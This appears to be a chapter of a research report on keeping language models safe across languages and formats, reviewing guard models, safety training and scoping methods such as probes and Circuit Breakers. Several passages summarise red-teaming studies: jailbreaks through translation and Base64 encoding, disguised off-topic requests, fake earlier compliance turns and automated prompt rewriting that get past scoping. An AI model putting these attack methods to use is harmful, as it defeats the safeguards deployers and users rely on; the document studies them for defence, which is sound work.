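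Most outside tests come from teams with their own guards. These tests generally show that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard work well in common languages. *PGuard* (2026), for example, found that PolyGuard-Qwen 7B was the best of the guards it compared at classifying PolyGuardPrompts requests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that PolyGuard scored 88.9 on that test for English requests and 85.7 for the less common languages as a group. On a second test with a different set of languages, the corresponding scores were 87.5 and 76.6. PolyGuard's developers built PolyGuardPrompts, so the second test is probably a better guide to how PolyGuard handles unfamiliar languages.

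HaloGuard 2.0 scored 83.1 on the PolyGuardPrompts responses, 5 points above the best earlier guard. But its developers had used its failures on that benchmark to generate more training data, so the score may overstate how well it does on new text.

Guards can generalize to new languages too. *CREST* (2025) reports that its guard scored nearly as well in low-resource languages it wasn't trained on as in the languages it was trained on. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small jailbreak detector on 3,471 prompts in 11 languages. Their method teaches the detector to represent jailbreaks with the same intent similarly across languages. The detector scored 98.5 overall and 97.1 in languages absent from its training data.

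Another option is to translate the text into English before checking it. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. Translating adds a step to every message, and the results depend on the quality of the translation. Training on local data may work better where such data exists. The same review reports that LionGuard 2, a moderation tool for Singapore, performed worse when its developers trained it on literal translations.

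False alarms are a larger problem in ordinary use than in these tests. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and a guard wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, it will block about 20 harmless messages for every harmful one sent. If the guard had a higher false-alarm rate in Swahili, this would affect people who write in Swahili most.

### Whether a developer can cover enough

Extending safety training to more languages has a practical advantage over removing languages from the pretraining data, because researchers have measured its effect on harmful answers and often found it to be large. Much of the benefit carries over to languages not included in the safety training, so each language doesn't need a separate effort. A developer could train on a varied set of languages, test the others, and add examples only where refusals remain weak. Extending safety training would also keep the model useful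 to people whose languages it learned by accident.

Safety training and guard models are likely to be weakest in the rarest languages, which models understand too poorly to refuse or flag harmful requests reliably. More pretraining text in those languages might help more than further safety examples, but it would also make any harmful answers more useful. Training a model to refuse more often won't correct false advice, such as the product recommendations in Hausa, and later fine-tuning may undo some of the safety training.

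Formats are harder to cover than languages. The MSafeTemp data contains only single messages, though some include jailbreak tricks, and its developers leave longer conversations to future work. Attackers can also keep inventing new codes, so a developer who keeps adding formats to the safety training might never catch up unless refusals learned on some codes carry over to new ones, as they often do between languages. Self-distillation could in principle use encoded requests instead of Bengali ones, with the teacher given the decoded text, but Qin and colleagues tested only human languages.

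## Restricting a model to its purpose

The developer of a narrow product can specify what the model should do and have it decline everything else, which researchers call scoping, instead of extending safety training to more languages and formats. A bank's assistant that discusses only accounts would decline a dangerous request in Base64 and a request for a poem for the same reason, that both are outside its purpose.

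### Passive and active scoping

Casper (2023), in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, distinguished two kinds of scoping. Passive scoping keeps only the abilities that the developer specifies, while active scoping removes only those that the developer names, such as knowledge of how to make biological weapons. Casper argued that passive scoping could help with unforeseen dangers, since a developer can remove an ability without knowing about it.

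Computer security has a similar rule, the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access that its job requires. A payroll clerk can't open medical files, even if nobody has worked out what harm the clerk could do with them. Hernandez applies this principle to language models in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a 2025 master's thesis at MIT. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues make the same comparison in a forum post, and recommend blocking by default instead of responding to each unsafe behaviour as it appears.

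The analogy is weak because an administrator can close one folder without affecting the others, but a model's abilities overlap. The language skills the bank's assistant needs to deal with customers are also enough to write a threatening letter. Casper recognized part of this problem, warning that a model trained only on strictly selected data might not be capable enough for many uses, and might still learn harmful things from data that looks harmless.

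Passive scoping also can't protect against dangers that fall within the model's purpose. A chemistry tutor has to discuss chemical reactions, so its developer still needs ordinary safety training for the dangerous ones. The argument about unforeseen dangers therefore holds only for abilities the model doesn't need for its purpose.

Most scoping leaves the model's abilities in place and only changes when it uses them. An attacker who gets past the restriction can use all of those abilities.

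### Assistants that go off topic

Companies have struggled even with this weaker kind of scoping. In March 2026, people found that Chipotle's ordering assistant would answer programming questions and write code, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* One developer then connected it to a coding tool as a free substitute for paid services. Chipotle fixed the problem, which CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) called a minor embarrassment at most. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* describes similar behaviour in Amazon's assistant.

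These responses were out of scope, but none gave anyone dangerous help. Other cases come closer to doing so. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that the chatbot of AutoRabit, which makes tools for software developers, gave advice on doses of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers used system prompts to turn each model into 21 different assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. The prompts listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, with rules against manipulation and examples of refusals. The researchers then sent 3,351 unrelated exam questions, first unchanged and then disguised by a language model, which rewrote each one to look like part of the assistant's job. The table gives the English results in percent.

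| Model | Relevant requests answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

Llama 3.3 answered nearly every off-topic question that was disguised as an on-topic one. Mistral answered far fewer, but it also refused more than a quarter of its intended users. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, did well on all three measures, so a system prompt can keep a strong model on topic. It doesn't always do so, since Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and an earlier version of Claude Opus to go off topic by rewriting requests further.

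When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 the role of a human resources assistant, it refused off-topic questions less often after it had answered a disguised one. Its refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones.

Lei and colleagues tested a simple remedy, adding a reminder after each user message that told the model to go back to its system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still answered 98.3% of relevant requests. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, answered only 56.6% of relevant requests with the reminder, down from 96.7%. The researchers didn't redesign the disguises to get around the reminder, as a determined attacker would.

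Developers can also shift the model's activations towards refusal while it runs. When Lei and colleagues did this with a small Qwen3 model acting as a bank assistant, its refusals of disguised questions rose from 24% to 45%, but it handled relevant requests somewhat worse. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that its method balanced refusal and over-refusal better than competing methods in models that handle both images and text.

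### Training a model to decline

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of scoping methods. The researchers worked mainly with Mistral 7B and repeated some tests on IBM's Granite 7B and on versions of Llama with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used ten types of request, including judging whether a review is positive, summarizing articles, solving math problems and answering general questions. In each experiment, some types were the model's purpose and others were examples of what to decline. The researchers kept the remaining types out of training to see whether the model would decline those too.

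In the version published in 2026, Yunis and colleagues define a scoped model as a function *f* that gives an ordinary answer to any relevant request *q* and a refusal, written ⊥, to any other:

$$f(q) = \begin{cases}\text{an answer} & \text{if } q \text{ is relevant}\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A scoped model must also still answer relevant requests well. Scoping teaches a model to refuse nearly all possible requests, whereas safety training covers only a small part of them. No developer can collect examples of every irrelevant request, so the results on types of request absent from training matter most.

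The researchers compared these methods:

- **System prompt:** The developer tells the model its purpose and instructs it to decline anything else. All the other methods used this prompt as well.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** The model learns to give correct answers to relevant requests and one fixed refusal to the rest.
- **DPO:** The model learns to prefer the correct answer for relevant requests and the refusal for irrelevant ones.
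- **Probe:** A small classifier reads the model's activations and decides whether to let it answer. The model itself doesn't change.
- **Circuit Breakers:** Training disrupts the model's activations on irrelevant requests.
- **Fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.**

Circuit Breakers, which other researchers had designed to stop harmful answers, doesn't teach the model to say anything in particular. If *h* is the model's activations before training and *h′* its activations during training, the method minimizes

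$$\alpha\,\lVert h'_{\text{relevant}} - h_{\text{relevant}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h'_{\text{irrelevant}},\, h_{\text{irrelevant}})\big)$$

where α and β set the weight of each part and change during training. The first part keeps the activations for relevant requests where they were. The second penalizes activations for irrelevant requests that still point in their old direction. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if a request used to produce the activations (3, 4) and now produces (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty disappears.

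The rest of the model then receives activations it can't use, and its answer breaks down, often into a single repeated token. A company using this method would probably want to detect this and show the customer a proper message.

### Requests unlike those in training

The next table gives refusal rates in percent for Mistral 7B with two different purposes. In the first experiment, the purpose was six types of text task, such as summarizing and writing dialogue, and the model was trained to decline math problems and simple programs. The second experiment swapped the two groups. In both, exam-style questions and general requests were absent from training.

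| Method | Text purpose: relevant | Text purpose: irrelevant, new type | Math purpose: relevant | Math purpose: irrelevant, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| DPO | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |

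With every method except the system prompt, models refused at least 95% of irrelevant requests of the types used in training. A developer who tested only those types would have thought the problem was solved.

For the text purpose, the fine-tuned model was worse at declining new types of request than the model with only the system prompt. Its training examples showed refusals only for math and programs, so it probably learned to refuse just those. When the examples to decline covered six types of text task, fine-tuning raised refusals of new types from 28% to 52%. The purpose also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more varied examples.

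Yunis and colleagues tested variety more directly by keeping the number of irrelevant examples at 2,048 and drawing them from an increasing number of types. As variety increased, fine-tuned models became much better at declining new types. Circuit Breakers did relatively well with little variety but tended to lose its advantage as variety grew, perhaps because it had to push many different activations away from their old directions at once.

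Variety in the irrelevant examples may help fine-tuning so much because it discourages the model from learning too narrow a rule. Suppose the model's purpose is to judge film reviews and every irrelevant example is a math problem. "Refuse math" and "refuse anything that isn't a film review" both fit the training data, so nothing in training favours the broader rule. Adding recipes, poems and legal questions makes a list of forbidden subjects longer and harder to learn, while the broader rule stays the same.

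This weakens the argument that passive scoping covers dangers nobody foresaw. A developer can write "decline everything else" in one line, but a model that learns the rule from examples may learn only to decline things like those examples. Jailbreaks exploit the same weakness to get around safety training. The results for the probe and Circuit Breakers show that the rule can generalize much better, though the probe refused 19% of relevant requests for the text purpose.

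For the text purpose, fine-tuning also led to better answers to relevant requests, scoring 0.46 out of 1 compared with 0.25 for both the system prompt and Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning had taught the model the tasks as well as the refusals. Circuit Breakers was also hard to tune because small changes in the number of training steps made a large difference. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied examples are hard to get. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and the researchers could even restrict a model to summarizing news so that it declined to summarize anything else.

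Delcourt and colleagues got similar results when they tried to restrict two smaller Llama models to science and technology questions. Prompts worked poorly, but classifiers applied to the models' activations separated these questions from others with more than 90% accuracy at the best layers. Before any scoping, the models answered only 33% and 48% of the science and technology questions correctly, so the experiment is limited evidence of whether scoping preserves a capable model's skills.

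### Scoping under attack

Yunis and colleagues also tried to get the scoped versions of Mistral 7B to answer irrelevant requests. Their attacks included false instructions about the model's purpose, earlier conversation turns in which the model had complied, requests encoded in Base64, and software that kept rewriting a request until it worked. They assumed the attacker could change only the user's message.

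The system prompt and plain fine-tuning performed poorly, and DPO failed often. Circuit Breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance overall. The probe also performed well but rejected more relevant requests. None of the methods was close to perfect. The researchers had the resources to run the rewriting software on only ten prompts per type of request.

The differences may come from where in the prompt each method changes the model's activations. Fine-tuning and DPO mostly altered them near the end, whereas Circuit Breakers altered them throughout. A change that affects only the last few tokens might be easier to get around, though Yunis and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

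Base64-encoded requests appeared to get past every method, but the answers were mostly generic greetings or invalid code. A model of this size probably couldn't read the requests, so the result is weak evidence about whether scoping would stop a stronger model from answering them.

### Removing the ability itself

In the thesis, Hernandez tried to limit the model's abilities without retraining it from scratch. Hernandez built filters from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many separate features, ideally each with a recognizable meaning. The filters were meant to keep what the model's purpose requires and restrict the rest. They made models safer than prompting or fine-tuning with LoRA did, but Hernandez concludes that they could be improved.

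The features themselves may be a limitation. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in jailbreak prompts. Simple classifiers trained on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of jailbreak, while those trained on sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the new kinds. Detecting intent is a different task from filtering out abilities, but a filter also can't use information that its features don't capture.

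Active scoping of a finished model is usually called unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that it is most promising for specific, identifiable data, such as one person's private records. Abilities are much harder to remove. A model that has unlearned how to make a dangerous chemical may still derive the method from the ordinary chemistry it retains, and removing that too would hurt legitimate users. Fine-tuning on a few examples can also restore what seemed to have been removed. Filtering the data before pretraining avoids some of these problems, but few companies that build on a model can pretrain their own.

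By this reasoning, unlearning Swahili would be more like removing an ability than deleting a record. A model's knowledge of Swahili includes vocabulary, grammar and connections to what it learned in other languages, and nobody could list all of it for deletion.

A precisely defined danger can still be hard to block. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to stop models from giving real help with just one task, making a bomb. Safety training, further training on known attacks, and classifiers that check inputs or outputs each failed against at least one kind of attack. The researchers' own classifier, which reads the user's request together with the model's answer, did better than these defences but still failed in some circumstances. The models date from 2024, and Anthropic's deployed classifiers have since caught nearly all attempts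 with most known jailbreaks. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that a short list of forbidden subjects would be easy to enforce.

### Declining unsupported languages

A developer could apply passive scoping to languages by having the model decline requests in any language it doesn't support. Meta, for example, could recommend a filter for Llama 4 that forwards text in the 12 supported languages to the model and answers everything else with a fixed message. The filter would only have to identify the language of a request, which is usually easier than judging whether the request is harmful. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model could remove the filter, so it would mainly protect public services built on Llama.

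The gain in security would depend on the model. An English-only rule would remove a weakness in Olmo 3.1 32B, but it would do little for Qwen3.5 27B or Llama 3.3, which were not much safer in English than in translation. It would also not prevent jailbreaks in English.

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 100,000 messages in Swahili, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, and the model would comply with 14% of the harmful ones. Refusing all Swahili messages would prevent 14 harmful answers but also turn away 99,900 harmless messages, or about 7,100 for each harmful answer prevented. This could still be worthwhile if those 14 answers gave serious help with a weapon, but not if they were mostly insults.

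If a general assistant declined requests in Swahili, people who also write English could switch languages, but those who write only Swahili would lose the service. That loss would matter much more for a question about a child's medicine than for a bread recipe. A bank has a better case for declining, because its staff may be unable to check the assistant's Swahili answers about accounts. It can also refer the customer to someone who speaks Swahili, which a general assistant often can't do.

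Some evidence suggests that narrow assistants can stay on topic without such a rule. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, Llama 3.3 refused 20.3% of disguised off-topic questions in Hindi, compared with 4.2% in English, and Qwen3 235B refused 61.6% compared with 28.7%. Both models still answered more than 97% of relevant requests in Hindi. The researchers translated the disguises from English, which may have made them less convincing. Hindi also has far more text online than languages such as Swahili, so the result may not extend to them.

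The model, or a filter in front of it, also has to recognize a language to decline it. Language classifiers make the same mistakes with users' messages as with training data, and chat messages are often very short. The filter would have to check the model's answers too, because a user can write in English and ask for a reply in Swahili. The developer could instead train the model to decline unsupported languages, but the training examples can't include every language, and the model may fail to decline the ones they leave out.

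A less drastic rule would have the assistant decline only certain subjects in unsupported languages. It could give a Swahili speaker the bread recipe but decline questions about toxic chemicals. This still requires a classifier that understands some Swahili, but telling chemistry from cooking is easier than telling a dangerous chemistry question from a harmless one.
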